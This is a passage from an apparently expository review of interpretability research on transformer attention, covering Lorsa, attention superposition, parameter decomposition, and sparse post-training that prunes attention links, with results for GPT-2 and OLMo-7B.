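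He and colleagues report that about 25 percent of Lorsa's units are spread across several original heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" unit wouldn't qualify, since both original heads are recognisable as induction heads. A head that performs three functions isn't enough either, because it can write the results in different directions that later layers can separate without using other heads.

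In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the trained matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They chose the pieces so that any one text needs only a few, and removing even the most damaging combination of the others has little effect. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query pieces and key pieces, and the researchers calculated the strength of each pair at each distance between tokens.

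One such pair favours recent tokens in nearly all heads of the second layer. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. The heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but mostly read different information from the tokens they attend to. This is good evidence for a shared matching rule in one small model, although previous-token attention is also easy to recognise in a single head.

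### Training a model to use few links

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, discussed earlier for long texts, adds a gate to every link between two tokens. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open. The model samples a 0 or a 1 from that probability and multiplies the attention probability by the result. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction error at a chosen target. The gate acts after the softmax, so closing the links to tokens 1 and 3 in the three-token example would leave attention values of 0, 0.245 and 0.

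| Model | Links kept | Prediction error before | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. The increases correspond to about 2 and 4 percent in perplexity. For GPT-2, on 64-token texts, 0.22 percent is fewer than ten links per head.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* then compares the size of the circuits that account for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. Copying a sequence of letters took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty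 in the original.

This last case only partly matches Kamath and colleagues' finding, although the paper presents the two as agreeing. The "opposite" features acted on the query in Haiku, but mainly on the keys in the sparse GPT-2. These circuits also describe only the retrained model, even if it was trained partly to imitate the original's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says the method's main limitation is that it needs fine-tuning. This matters a lot to someone auditing the original model, but little to someone who plans to use the sparse one.

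### Are the units products of the method?

Feature contributions can add up exactly to the score even if the model doesn't use those features. Another autoencoder might have a single feature for "Aunt Sally" in place of "name" and "name of an aunt". The query features "a name comes next" and "aunt" would then contribute 1 each. The total would still be 2, but the negative contribution would be gone.

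Readable descriptions are also weak evidence, because automated tools produce plausible explanations even for random features, as *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) notes. This weakens one argument for Lorsa, that its heads scored about as well as sparse-autoencoder features in an automated test (better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15). *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that the practical success of such methods, including Lorsa, isn't a direct test of whether superposition exists.

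A method's design can also determine how finely it divides attention behaviour into units. Luger and colleagues object that each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so a single behaviour such as copying has to be split across many heads. Lorsa's catalogue does contain separate induction heads for last names, for abbreviations and for words after "and". Earlier work by He and colleagues supports Lorsa by showing that it recovers head types others had found without it, and that its query-key circuits aren't just copies of the original ones. But recovering known types is better evidence for the broad categories than for the fine divisions within them.

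Bushnaq and colleagues avoid part of the objection by splitting the model's own parameters instead of training a substitute with a different form. Their method still selects for pieces that are simple and few, and they concede that calling these pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching features without a trained dictionary. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) doesn't need one either, because it takes its directions from standard matrix algebra. In that paper's toy model, attention split into a few large terms only when the relevant features were present, and in Pythia the splits generally became sparser during training. These results are a useful control, because neither difference should have appeared if the algebra alone produced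 sparse results.

Interventions such as the banana experiment provide stronger support. Changing a feature shows that its direction affects attention, but not that the model uses the feature as a unit, because changing any overlapping direction would have some effect. Predicting behaviour on new texts is a stricter test. The explanation of the country head passed this test when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast", but the simple rule for years failed.

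Luger and colleagues propose testing decomposition by trying to find weights for three separate heads that each do one of the line-length head's jobs and together reproduce its output. They chose this head because its jobs are unusually easy to tell apart, so a method that can't separate them is unlikely to succeed on the multiple-choice head.
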